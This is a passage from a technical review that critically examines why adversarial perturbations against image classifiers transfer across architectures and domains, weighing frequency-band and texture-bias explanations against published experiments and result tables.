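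In a workshop version of their paper, Yang and colleagues label low frequencies as colour, middle frequencies as shape and structure, and high frequencies as texture. On this view, domains do not share texture, which is the opposite of the texture explanation.

### Where the assumption came from

The bands come from research on domain generalization, which tries to make networks trained on one kind of image work on another. In *FSDR*, Huang, Guan and colleagues (2021) wanted networks trained on computer-generated street scenes to work on photographs. They split each image into 64 frequency components, deleted one band at a time from the training images, and tested the resulting classifiers on ImageNet photographs. They called a band domain-specific if deleting it raised accuracy on the photographs, and common to both domains if deleting it lowered accuracy.

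| Deleted components (0 is the lowest frequency) | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2 | |
| 0 | 68.6 | +3.4 |
| 1 | 67.1 | +1.9 |
| 2–3 | 62.3 | −2.9 |
| 4–7 | 62.7 | −2.5 |
| 8–15 | 64.6 | −0.6 |
| 16–31 | 64.9 | −0.3 |
| 32 and above | 67.4 | +2.2 |

This is thin evidence for a rule about all domains. It comes from one pair of datasets, and the table includes no measure of chance variation. Deleting components 8–15 or 16–31, which together make up most of the middle band, had little effect.

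The choice of bands also explained only part of the benefit in the paper's main task, labelling every pixel of a street scene. On one set of real scenes, randomizing every component raised the overlap between predicted and true regions from 33.4% to 38.3%, while randomizing only half of them raised it to 44.8%.

Researchers disagree about which frequencies domains share. *Domain Generalization via Frequency-domain-based Feature Disentanglement and Interaction* (2022) treats high frequencies as consistent across domains because they contain the edges of objects, and treats only low frequencies as variable. Yang and colleagues also cite work that instead divides images into amplitudes, which vary between domains, and phases, which do not.

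Even if the street-scene result were reliable, it would not necessarily apply to attacks. It concerns frequencies that help a network recognise the same classes in two styles of image, whereas an attacker needs frequencies that mislead networks with different classes. A pattern can activate the filters of both networks without helping either recognise anything.

### The two modules

The first module randomizes half the images in each training batch:

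1. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8, presumably on the 0 to 255 scale.
2. Apply the discrete cosine transform to each colour channel.
3. Multiply each coefficient below 7, and each one from 112 upwards, by its own random factor between 0.99 and 1.01. Leave the middle coefficients alone.
4. Transform back, and give the result to the generator.

The limits of 7 and 112 are the earlier boundaries of 2 and 32, scaled from 64 components to an image 224 pixels wide.

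The random scaling is very weak. A 1% change shifts even a white image by at most 2.55 brightness levels, while the noise changes a typical pixel by 8. The noise also affects all frequencies equally, including the middle band that the module should preserve. In practice, the module mostly adds ordinary noise to the training images.

The second module is a loss. A filter splits the training image into two pictures, one containing only the middle band and the other containing everything else, and does the same to the perturbed image. The surrogate processes all four. If z_m and z′_m are the clean and perturbed features of the middle band, and z_lh and z′_lh are those of the low and high bands together, the loss is

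$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FACL}}=\mathrm{sim}(z_m,z'_m)-\mathrm{sim}(z_{lh},z'_{lh})$$

where sim is cosine similarity. The generator learns to minimize a weighted sum of this loss and the basic attack's loss. Without a perturbation, both similarities are 1 and the band loss is 0. A perturbation that lowers both to 0.4 also gives 0, but one that lowers only the middle-band similarity to 0.4 gives −0.6. The generator therefore gains most from damage confined to the middle band.

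The filter does not act on the perturbation itself, and the basic loss still rewards damage at any frequency. Yang and colleagues do not report the spectrum of their perturbations, so it is unclear how far the generator moved towards the middle band. The new loss also uses features from one convolutional layer later than the basic loss does, so the generator attacks two layers instead of one.

### What each module contributed

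The table gives the targets' remaining accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations over three training runs where Yang and colleagues report them. The surrogate is VGG-16.

| Generator | Birds, cars and aircraft | Seven ImageNet networks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic attack, as published | 51.07 | 24.86 |
| Basic attack, retrained | 49.73 ± 1.18 | 24.20 ± 0.71 |
| Middle band randomized | 48.17 | 22.99 |
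| High band randomized | 47.78 | 22.79 |
| All bands randomized | 47.24 | 21.68 |
| Low and high bands randomized | 46.24 ± 0.21 | 20.28 ± 1.25 |
| Band loss only | 45.36 ± 0.38 | 20.70 ± 0.61 |
| Both modules | 44.05 ± 1.25 | 19.66 ± 0.67 |

Randomizing all bands achieved 55% of the full method's gain over the published baseline and 44% of its gain over the retrained one. The retrained baseline is the fairer comparison because the same group trained it alongside the other versions.

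In the main text, Yang and colleagues compare all-band randomization with their full method and attribute the 3.19-point difference to preserving the middle band. But their supplement lists the all-band version alongside the randomization module alone, so it apparently did not use the band loss. If so, the like-for-like difference is only 1 point (47.24% versus 46.24%).

Randomizing only the middle band is the opposite of what the assumption implies should work, yet it still did slightly better than the retrained baseline. Yang and colleagues suggest that the added noise may explain this. Training a generator with the noise but without any scaling would have tested that explanation.

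The band loss has a larger effect, about 4 points compared with the retrained baseline. But Yang and colleagues did not try reversing the bands, so that the low and high features are pushed apart while the middle ones are held together. They also did not try adding a loss on the second layer without filtering. When they moved the band boundaries, the attack still did better than the baseline. They take this as support for the middle band, but the same result would appear if the exact band did not matter.

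They checked image quality, and their figures correspond to a typical change of about 9.4 levels per pixel for the basic attack and 9.5 for the new one. This small difference helps to rule out larger changes as the cause.

Zhang and colleagues extended the basic attack without assuming anything about frequency, and their results were similar or better with two of the three surrogates. The table gives the remaining accuracy, in per cent, on birds, cars and aircraft.

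| Surrogate | Basic attack | With random normalization | With attention | FACL-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 51.07 | 43.17 | 40.65 | 44.05 |
| VGG-19 | 58.71 | 47.78 | 42.68 | 47.86 |
| DenseNet-169 | 29.23 | 27.72 | 20.75 | 19.05 |

The new method did best only with DenseNet-169, the surrogate that Yang and colleagues used to choose the strength of the noise and scaling. A later attack on individual neurons, *NAT*, reached 40.94% without selecting a frequency band.

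### Changing architecture as well as domain

Steering a generator towards the middle frequencies also improved the attack within ImageNet, where average remaining accuracy fell from 24.86% to 19.66%. On Inception-v3, it fell from 41.20% to 29.97%, a larger improvement than the average on birds, cars and aircraft. This is not what we would expect if the middle band is useful because domains share it, since steering should then help mainly when the domain changes. Vision transformers lost only 2 to 3 points more accuracy than under the basic attack.

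None of the bird, car and aircraft classifiers was a VGG network, so every test with VGG-16 as the surrogate changed both the domain and the architecture. Better transfer between architectures could therefore also explain the attack's better results on these targets. The classifiers were pretrained on ImageNet, which makes this explanation more likely.

The frequencies that work best for an attack can also differ between architectures. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), concentrating a perturbation on the best frequency for ResNet-50, instead of spreading it over many frequencies, raised the success rate on that network by 5 to 8.5 points. The same choice lowered the success rate on a vision transformer by 21 points.

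### Three meanings of "middle"

Yang and colleagues' middle band is very wide, covering waves from 64 pixels per cycle down to 4, a factor of 16. Other researchers divide the spectrum so differently that it is easy to mistake their results for support or criticism. The table converts three sets of bands into pixels per cycle, for waves running straight across the image.

| Experiment | Low | Middle | High |
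|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Above 64 | 64 to 4 | 4 and below |
| Sharma and colleagues | Above 4.7 | In between | 2.2 and below |
| Deng and Karam | Above 5 | 4 to 2.3 | Only patterns that are fine in both directions |

Sharma and colleagues found that the low band did best in their comparison, but their low band contains nearly all of Yang and colleagues' middle band, so the two results are compatible.

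Deng and Karam (2020), in *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, trained universal perturbations separately on each of their frequency bands. The middle-band perturbation fooled an ImageNet network far more often than the low-band or high-band one. Most of that middle band lies in the range Yang and colleagues call high, so this result doesn't clearly support them. Adding the high band also improved transfer. With each of five networks as the surrogate, it raised the average fooling rate on the other four by 2 to 13 points.

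Deng and Karam's bands had unequal limits on perturbation size, because they based the limits on what people can see. The middle band had 44 of the 64 components in each block of the image, and the other two had 10 each. If every component reached its limit, a typical pixel would change by about 7 levels in the low band, 14 in the middle and 18 in the high. The low band may have done badly because its perturbations were weak, but that doesn't explain the high band's poor results, since its limits allowed the largest changes.

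Perturbations concentrated at high or low frequencies can also be strong attacks. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography* (2021), a universal perturbation without low frequencies fooled VGG-19, the network used to compute it, on 90.1% of images, compared with 94.4% for an unfiltered one. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes perturbations that transfer well between architectures and have most of their energy at very low frequencies. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models* (2024), which concerns networks that outline structures in three-dimensional scans, the low-frequency part of the perturbations caused most of the loss in performance for every network.

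### What a direct test would need

To test this directly, researchers would confine each perturbation to a narrow frequency band and give every band the same total energy. They would optimise each perturbation within its band and compare it with a random pattern with the same frequencies. They would use the same architecture for the surrogate and target models and train them from scratch in several domains, such as photographs, X-rays and handwritten digits.

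They would then compare each band's effect on a second network from the surrogate's own domain with its effect on networks from other domains. If Yang and colleagues are right, middle-band perturbations should lose little of their effect when the domain changes, much less than low- and high-band perturbations lose. If the middle band instead did best by the same margin in every domain, networks would simply be more sensitive to that band.

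No published experiment seems to meet all these conditions. *Towards Imperceptible Universal Attacks on Texture Recognition* (2020) probably comes closest. It computed universal perturbations on each of six collections of textures and materials and tested them on the others, using the same architecture for surrogate and target. An ordinary attack kept every pixel's change within 10 levels. A second attack set a separate limit for each frequency and generally allowed more change at high frequencies. For each collection, the table gives the fooling rate in per cent, averaged over the perturbations computed on the other five.

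| Target collection | Ordinary attack | Separate frequency limits | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTD | 43.5 | 71.2 | +27.6 |
| FMD | 53.1 | 71.7 | +18.6 |
| KTH-TIPS-2b | 30.6 | 34.9 | +4.3 |
| 4DLF | 80.1 | 81.9 | +1.8 |
| GTOS | 22.8 | 14.3 | −8.6 |
| MINC | 46.7 | 31.1 | −15.6 |

The new limits helped greatly on some collections and hurt on others. This suggests that a frequency profile that suits one domain can work poorly on another, even when both contain close-up photographs of surfaces. However, the two attacks differed in energy, so the frequencies may not be the only cause.

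Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, filtered the training images from SVHN, CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, so that some networks saw only low frequencies and others only high ones. They then tested how well perturbations made on these networks transferred to ordinary networks for the same dataset. On all three datasets, perturbations transferred less well when the filter removed more of the spectrum, whether it kept the low or the high frequencies. They conclude that an effective perturbation must use a wide part of the spectrum. Perturbations in a band that spans a factor of 16 could therefore transfer well because the band is wide, even if the domains have no special frequencies in common.

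## Texture bias and what networks in different domains rely on

A texture can contain any mixture of frequencies, so the experiments with filtered perturbations don't settle whether texture explains transfer. The texture explanation starts from the claim that networks recognise objects in unperturbed images more by texture than by shape.

### The cue-conflict experiment

The best-known evidence for this claim comes from images in which shape and texture disagree. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made these images for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) using style transfer, which keeps the layout of one image and takes the texture from another. A standard ResNet-50 classified one of them, a cat with elephant skin, as an Indian elephant.

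The experiment started with pictures of 160 objects on white backgrounds and 48 textures, drawn from 16 everyday classes such as cats, bottles and trucks. All four networks classified all of these pictures correctly. The pictures were then combined into 1,280 images whose shape and texture conflicted, and the networks and ten people classified them, the people after a brief look. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

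One likely reason is that networks can classify ImageNet images well without using outlines. Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 in which each feature depends only on a small patch of the image. They trained and tested these networks on ImageNet and on Stylized-ImageNet, a copy in which each photograph has the surface style of a randomly chosen painting. The table shows the percentage of images for which the correct class was among a network's five highest scores.

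| Largest patch a feature can cover | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 9 by 9 pixels | 70.0 | 10.0 |
| 17 by 17 pixels | 80.3 | 29.3 |
| 33 by 33 pixels | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| No such limit (ResNet-50) | 92.9 | 79.0 |

Small patches provide much of the information needed to classify ordinary photographs, but they help little when surface textures are misleading. Training an ordinary ResNet-50 on the stylized images raised the share of its choices based on shape from 22% to 81%.

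The stylized training started from ImageNet weights, so the two versions of ResNet-50 may still have similar early filters. This makes them a useful pair for testing attacks, because if one resists a perturbation better, the cause is more likely to be in the later layers.

### Training data and augmentation

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) asked in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* whether the preference for texture comes from the architecture or from training. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images of large letters made of small copies of another letter. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, so their architecture doesn't prevent them from using shape.

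Standard ImageNet training, however, uses random crops that can cover as little as 8% of the photograph. Such a crop often cuts off the outline but leaves plenty of fur. Using only central crops raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Distorting the colours, blurring the images and adding noise also raised it, and the effects added up. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it, and all figures are in per cent.

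| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise | 36.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 75.9 |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 73.5 |
| Stronger changes and longer training | 62.2 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 71.1 |

Shape bias is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers. For the standard network this is 11.7/(11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%. The measure ignores the 40% of images on which the network's answer matched neither cue, so the network is described as 80% texture-biased even though it gave the texture answer on only 48.4% of the images.

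The preference is also easy to reverse. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) describes a ResNet that was trained on stylized images, then fine-tuned on ordinary ones, and ended with a texture bias of 79.7%.

Networks that classify images by texture still represent shape. Hermann and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the output of AlexNet's convolutional layers, using images whose shape and texture conflicted, and it identified the shape in 77.9% of them and the texture in 65.6%. AlexNet itself favoured texture, so the preference seems to arise partly in the last few layers, where some of the shape information is lost.

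### From texture preference to transfer

None of these experiments involves an adversarial attack, and Hermann and colleagues say only that texture bias "may be related" to adversarial vulnerability. Concluding from texture bias that perturbations transfer between domains requires several further assumptions.

A cue-conflict image replaces the whole surface of an object, while a perturbation barely changes it, so the argument assumes that a network can mistake such a faint pattern for a new surface. The earlier "shower curtain" and "window screen" errors suggest that this can happen, but they came from ImageNet networks, which have classes for those objects.

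Explaining transfer by texture bias also assumes that networks in other domains rely on texture, and that the same false texture confuses all of them. A network that distinguishes dogs by their coats and one that distinguishes healthy from diseased tissue could both rely on texture but respond to different textures, so a false texture that fools one might not fool the other.

Finally, the argument depends on the assumption that relying on shape would offer some protection. But a perturbation can create false edges as well as false textures, and those edges can break up an outline. Co and colleagues fooled a network trained on stylized images almost as often as an ordinary one when they computed the perturbation on the stylized-image network itself.

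### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute even the starting point. They have three objections to the cue-conflict experiment:

- The "texture" carried colour and recognisable parts with it. In a boat filled with chair texture, for instance, pieces of chairs remain visible.
- The texture covered the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence from all positions received far more of it than of the shape.
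- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

The last objection affects only the human results. The first is partly a disagreement about what "texture" means, since Geirhos and colleagues deliberately counted a crowd of bottles as a texture. The second is the most serious for the networks' percentages, because the problem it describes would produce a texture preference even in a network that used both cues equally well.

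Burgert and colleagues also argue that a forced choice measures which cue is more noticeable, not which one the network relies on. They instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid of tiles and shuffled them. A 3 by 3 grid destroys the overall outline, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up local shapes. To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges by averaging each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

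They used 800 ImageNet photographs from the same 16 classes, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. This time the twenty participants chose from written class names, and each person saw only one version of each photograph. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
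|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| Vision transformer | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The standard ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy when local shapes were broken up, but only a fifth of it when the surface was smoothed. With modern training, the same architecture retained more than twice as much accuracy in the local-shape test, so ResNet-50's dependence on local shape also varies with training.

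The comparison is uneven, though. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, a nearly identical bilateral filter leaves 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle leaves only 18% of the shape, so images "without texture" still have about half of it. A fairer test would remove equal shares of each cue, but equal shares are hard to define because one measure tracks edges and the other tracks fine variation.

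Shuffling also creates false edges where the tiles meet. As a control, Burgert and colleagues copied just the tile borders from shuffled images onto intact ones. With an 8 by 8 grid, these lines cover about 12% of the pixels. With the lines alone, the standard ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy and ConvNeXtV2 kept 91%. With full shuffling, the ResNet-50 kept only 7%, so shuffling does much more than add false edges.

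The lines changed pixels by far more than an adversarial perturbation could. Their effect still fits the shared-features explanation at least as well as the texture explanation, because an early filter would pass false edges on to later layers.

### Is local shape the same as an early edge?

The size of the tiles shows that "local shape" means something larger than the simple edges that first-layer filters detect, so the suppression results do not directly support the shared-features explanation.

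With a 6 by 6 grid, each tile of a 224-pixel image is about 37 pixels wide. A 3 by 3 filter, like those in VGG-16's first layer, falls entirely within one tile at about 91% of its positions, and a 7 by 7 filter, like those in ResNet-50's first layer, does so at about 74%. At these positions the filter gives the same response as before, but in a different place. The standard ResNet-50 thus lost 72% of its accuracy even though most of its first-layer responses changed only in location.

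The shuffle destroys the way edges combine into patterns some tens of pixels wide, such as an eye or part of a wheel. Middle layers detect patterns of this size. A unit in VGG-16's third pooling layer, which Zhang and colleagues attacked, covers a patch 44 pixels wide. If photograph classifiers depend most on patterns of about that size, that would help explain why attacks on this layer work well against them. This fits Nakka and Salzmann's argument for middle layers better than it fits an account based on the first layer.

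Local shape also overlaps with what Geirhos and colleagues call texture. A BagNet with 33-pixel patches classifies images from regions too small to contain an object's outline, so its success counts as evidence for texture. But only about 3% of its patch positions would fall entirely within one shuffled tile, so shuffling would disturb nearly everything it uses, and the resulting drop in accuracy would count as reliance on local shape. The two groups may largely be describing the same mid-sized patterns under different names.

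### Reliance in different domains

The suppression method doesn't need conflicting images, so it also works for classes such as diseases or types of land, which have no obvious outline to fill with another texture. Burgert and colleagues applied it to ResNet-50 networks for ordinary photographs, medical images and remote sensing (aerial and satellite pictures). To compare tasks with different numbers of classes, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing gives 0 and accuracy on intact images gives 1:

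$$\text{relative accuracy}=\frac{A_{\text{suppressed}}-A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{chance}}}$$

With four classes, chance is 25%. A network that falls from 85% to 55% then has a relative accuracy of 0.5.

On ordinary photographs, breaking up local shape reduced accuracy the most. Across ImageNet's 1,000 classes, average relative accuracy was 0.24 after a 6 by 6 shuffle and 0.62 after smoothing, and 88% of classes depended more on local shape than on texture. The exceptions included corn, zebras, stone walls and spider webs, which are easy to recognise from a repeated pattern. "Spider web" was also a common wrong answer in the experiment with concentric circles.

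The results for medical images varied more. Removing colour caused a large drop on most of the datasets, which fits tasks such as classifying stained blood cells. Smoothing caused moderate losses on tissue and blood cells but made little difference on images of the retina and skin. The fifth medical dataset consists of chest X-rays, which have no colour, so the finding that medical networks rely on colour does not apply to the X-ray network used in the transfer experiments.

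Remote-sensing networks were the most sensitive to smoothing, and all five datasets showed a substantial loss. Many of their classes, such as farmland or housing, are areas covered by a pattern. Breaking up shape hurt these networks less than it hurt the photograph classifiers.

These differences weaken the idea that perturbations transfer because networks everywhere rely on texture, but they don't rule it out. A network can be vulnerable through a cue other than the one it relies on most. Smoothing the images reduced the accuracy of even the photograph classifiers.

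Pretraining on ImageNet makes the domains more alike. The medical and remote-sensing networks in the main comparison were trained from scratch. When Burgert and colleagues started from ImageNet weights instead, remote-sensing networks lost up to 20% less performance when texture or colour was removed and up to 7% more when shape was disrupted. A fine-tuned target may thus inherit some of the ImageNet network's reliance on particular cues along with its filters. The shifts were less consistent on medical images.

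### Texture-driven datasets and low frequencies

Equating texture with high frequencies, as Yang and colleagues did when they labelled the parts of the spectrum, can be misleading. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows why by comparing CIFAR-10 with datasets whose classes differ mainly in surface detail, including tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground.

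They applied the discrete cosine transform to each whole image and grouped the frequencies into diagonal bands, from low to high. To find out which bands a trained network used, they deleted one band at a time from the test images and recorded the drop in accuracy. In a separate experiment, they deleted the lowest-frequency bands from both the training and test images and trained a new network each time, to test whether the remaining bands were enough to learn the task.

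On the texture datasets, a few of the lowest-frequency bands accounted for most of the networks' decisions. The lowest band contributed 28% on ground types and 24% on tissue. Yet networks trained without the lowest bands did up to 10% better. On tissue, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 84% to 88%. On CIFAR-10, where the contributions were spread more evenly across bands, accuracy rose by only 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.3%.

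Şirin and colleagues interpret the low-frequency bands as shading, background and camera effects, which are easy to learn but less useful than fine surface detail. Even when classes differ in texture, a network trained on them can rely largely on other features.

The large drop in the one-band test may partly reflect how much deleting a band changes the image. Low frequencies are usually much stronger than high ones in photographs, and deleting the lowest band, which is the average brightness of each colour channel, changes every pixel. But the size of the change can't explain why networks improved when they were trained without the low-frequency bands. CIFAR-10 images also have most of their energy at low frequencies, yet they don't show such a lopsided pattern.

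Artificial fog and blur gave similar results. Light fog, which mostly alters low frequencies, cut accuracy on texture datasets by up to 70%, and removing low-frequency bands recovered up to 40%. Light blurring had little effect on the ordinary networks, but the stronger smoothing used by Burgert and colleagues caused a moderate loss on tissue images, so fine detail matters to some extent there.

Şirin and colleagues found that large pretrained models varied in how much they relied on the lowest-frequency bands. On the ground dataset, DINOv3, a recent general-purpose encoder, relied on them only slightly, while CLIP relied on them heavily, with its four lowest bands contributing 14%, 8%, 15% and 11%. Lowering the image resolution increased reliance on low-frequency bands. On the ground dataset, the lowest band's contribution rose from 28% to 47% when the image width fell from 224 to 56 pixels.

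These were everyday distortions, not attacks. But if the same networks are also sensitive to faint, gradual changes across an image, broad shading could easily fool them on a texture dataset, while the fine stripes that fool photograph classifiers could work poorly. That would be the opposite of what we would expect if texture meant fine detail.

### Attacks on networks trained with stylized images

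The most direct test of the texture explanation is to attack two similar networks that differ in how much they rely on texture. Cosgrove and Yuille (*Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection*, 2019) did this with an unusual surrogate, HED, a network that marks edges in photographs and has no object classes.

Perturbations computed with a budget of 16 to make the edge detector HED detect edges everywhere also cut the accuracy of an ImageNet ResNet-50 from 75.6% to 37.2%. When the perturbations' pixels were randomly rearranged, accuracy fell only to 71.4%, so nearly all of the damage came from their spatial pattern.

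This is good evidence that disturbing edge information harms classification, but weaker evidence that separately trained networks share edge filters, because HED started from VGG-16's ImageNet weights. VGG-16's accuracy also fell the most, from 71.3% to 15.9%.

Cosgrove and Yuille found that ordinary attacks on classifiers transferred much less well. Perturbations computed on VGG-16 harmed ResNet-50 no more than the rearranged pixels did. But that comparison attack seems unusually weak, because a similar attack transferred well from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 in Wang and colleagues' benchmark.

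HED produces edge maps at five depths, and attacking each one separately is another test of early features. Attacking the shallowest map was least effective, leaving ResNet-50 with 52.3% accuracy. Attacking the third left 38.9%, and the deepest 44.0%. A middle depth again worked best, here with a surrogate that had no class scores for the attack to overfit to.

Cosgrove and Yuille tested the role of texture by comparing the ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained on both ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet. The table shows accuracy in per cent under three attacks on HED.

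| Goal of the attack on HED | Ordinary ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 trained on both datasets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.6 | 74.1 |
| Raise its error in any way | 46.2 | 41.0 |
| Make it report no edges | 45.5 | 51.8 |
| Make it report edges everywhere | 35.0 | 48.8 |

The second network lost less accuracy than the first under two of the attacks and more under the third. If texture reliance were the main cause, it should have done better against all three. Cosgrove and Yuille suggest that the attacks that add or remove edges obscure texture, while the general attack damages shape. But they infer this from the accuracies, without measuring how much each perturbation changed shape or texture.

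Another, simpler explanation for the best result is that a network trained on stylized photographs may learn to ignore extra edges, whatever cue it uses to classify images, because those photographs are full of brushstrokes and other false edges. Hermann and colleagues made networks shape-biased by blurring images and distorting their colours. Such a network would be a useful third target because its training images contained no brushstrokes.

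*StyLess* (2023) describes modified copies of a surrogate that depend less on style, meaning feature-map statistics that reflect surface appearance. Ordinary attacks transferred poorly to these copies, and attacking them together with the original improved transfer to unseen models. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2023) improved transfer from Inception-v3 by mixing stylized versions of each image into the attack.

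Both results suggest that an attack transfers better when it depends less on how one surrogate responds to surface style. This fits poorly with the claim that attacks transfer because networks share a reliance on texture. However, varying the images or the surrogate in other ways, such as by random resizing, also tends to improve transfer, so the gain may not be due to style.

Results on direct attacks also conflict. In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020), networks trained on both ordinary and stylized images resisted attacks better than networks trained only on ordinary images, contrary to Co and colleagues' result.

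No published experiment seems to have made any of these comparisons across image domains. HED and the classifiers perform different tasks, but all were trained on everyday photographs. A suitable test would be fairly easy to run, since Geirhos and colleagues released their trained networks. One could train a generator against a chest X-ray network, preferably one without ImageNet weights, and apply its perturbations to the ordinary and stylized versions of ResNet-50. Gabor noise and the same perturbations with their pixels rearranged would serve as controls. If the texture explanation is right, the perturbations should harm the stylized version less, and the gap between the two versions should be smaller when the pixels are rearranged.

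### Frequency channels, shape bias and robustness

A link between frequency, shape and robustness could connect the explanations. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) looked for such a link in 76 networks and 14 people. They added noise to low-contrast grey photographs, one frequency band at a time, and measured how much noise reduced accuracy to 50%. An observer's "channel" is the set of bands in which a little noise is enough to reduce accuracy to that level.

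People's channel was one octave wide, so its highest frequency was twice its lowest. It covered waves of roughly 4 to 8 pixels per cycle in a 224-pixel image. The networks' channels were between 2.3 and 6 octaves wide, so noise that people could ignore still caused the networks to make errors. The Fourier sensitivity maps also showed sensitivity to a broad range of frequencies.

Networks with narrower channels tended to choose shape more often in the cue-conflict test. The channel's width, centre and peak sensitivity together explained 51% of the variation in shape bias. A narrow channel may cause a shape preference, or some types of training may produce both.

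For adversarial robustness, the same three properties explained 66% of the variation, but only among adversarially trained networks. These were apparently ten versions of one ResNet-50, and with so few networks, three unrelated measurements would explain about a third of the variation by chance. Unexpectedly, the more robust versions had wider channels. Subramanian and colleagues still suggest that narrowing the channel might make networks more robust. They attacked each network directly and did not test transfer.

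Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested that suggestion by changing which frequencies networks rely on. They began with networks trained to match recordings of activity in the human visual system. Among these, networks that relied more on the human channel tended to be more robust, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

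Shao and colleagues then trained other networks to favour particular frequencies. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the phases of all waves outside the chosen band, so that only that band retained a meaningful pattern. Favouring the human channel did not make the networks more robust and sometimes made them less so. Favouring low frequencies helped only a little, even though it shifted the frequencies the networks relied on much further than matching brain activity had. They conclude that the change in frequencies is probably a by-product of learning more human-like features and not the main reason for the added robustness.

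## Predicting which unseen datasets are vulnerable

A correct explanation of transfer should predict which classifiers an attack will harm. The best available test is the seven datasets in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, because Zhang and colleagues attacked all seven with the same generators, trained only on ImageNet photographs and against ImageNet networks.

The table gives their results for the basic feature loss with VGG-16 as the surrogate. The bird, car and aircraft figures are for ResNet-50 targets. Relative loss is the share of the target's clean accuracy that the attack removed. The last column shows how much relative loss varied across all four surrogates.

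| Dataset | Classes | Image width (pixels) | Clean accuracy (%) | Under attack (%) | Relative loss (%) | Range over four surrogates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 32 | 74.27 | 22.47 | 70 | 48–70 |
| Aircraft | 100 | 448 | 92.23 | 28.92 | 69 | 45–91 |
| Birds | 200 | 448 | 87.35 | 32.74 | 63 | 44–75 |
| Cars | 196 | 448 | 94.35 | 39.61 | 58 | 30–90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32 | 93.78 | 57.38 | 39 | 23–39 |
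| STL-10 | 10 | 96 | 77.59 | 69.45 | 10 | about 10 |
| SVHN | 10 | 32 | 96.03 | 90.44 | 6 | 6–10 |

Correcting for lucky guesses makes little difference. The rescaling that Burgert and colleagues use raises the relative loss on CIFAR-10 from 39% to 43% and changes it by less than 2 percentage points on the other datasets.

STL-10 and SVHN lost the least accuracy with every surrogate, but the order of the other five datasets changed with the surrogate. Accuracy on cars fell by 30% with VGG-19 as the surrogate and by 90% with DenseNet-169. The target's architecture matters as much. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the ResNet-50 car classifier lost 58% of its accuracy, while the other two car classifiers lost about 25% each. That gap is three times the gap between cars and aircraft on ResNet-50, so any forecast for a dataset also has to specify the network.

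### Likeness to ImageNet

An attack learned on ImageNet reduced accuracy by only 10% on STL-10 but by 70% on CIFAR-100, which has much smaller images. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that such an attack does most harm to datasets that resemble ImageNet. STL-10 is usually described as a collection of ImageNet photographs shrunk to 96 pixels, which would make it the dataset most similar to the generator's training images.

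Changing the domain weakened the attack very little for ResNet-50, so the bird, car and aircraft classifiers are weaker evidence for the idea than they first appear. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the attack removed 66% of the accuracy of an ImageNet ResNet-50, about the same as for the bird, car and aircraft ResNet-50s. With DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, the ImageNet ResNet-50 lost 91% of its accuracy, and the bird, car and aircraft versions lost 75%, 90% and 91%.

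This suggests that we can forecast the loss by running the attack on an ImageNet network of the same architecture and expecting a similar loss. The forecast would have been within 8 points in five of these six cases. But it probably works because the three classifiers started from ImageNet weights, and it can't be made for a small network that has no ImageNet counterpart.

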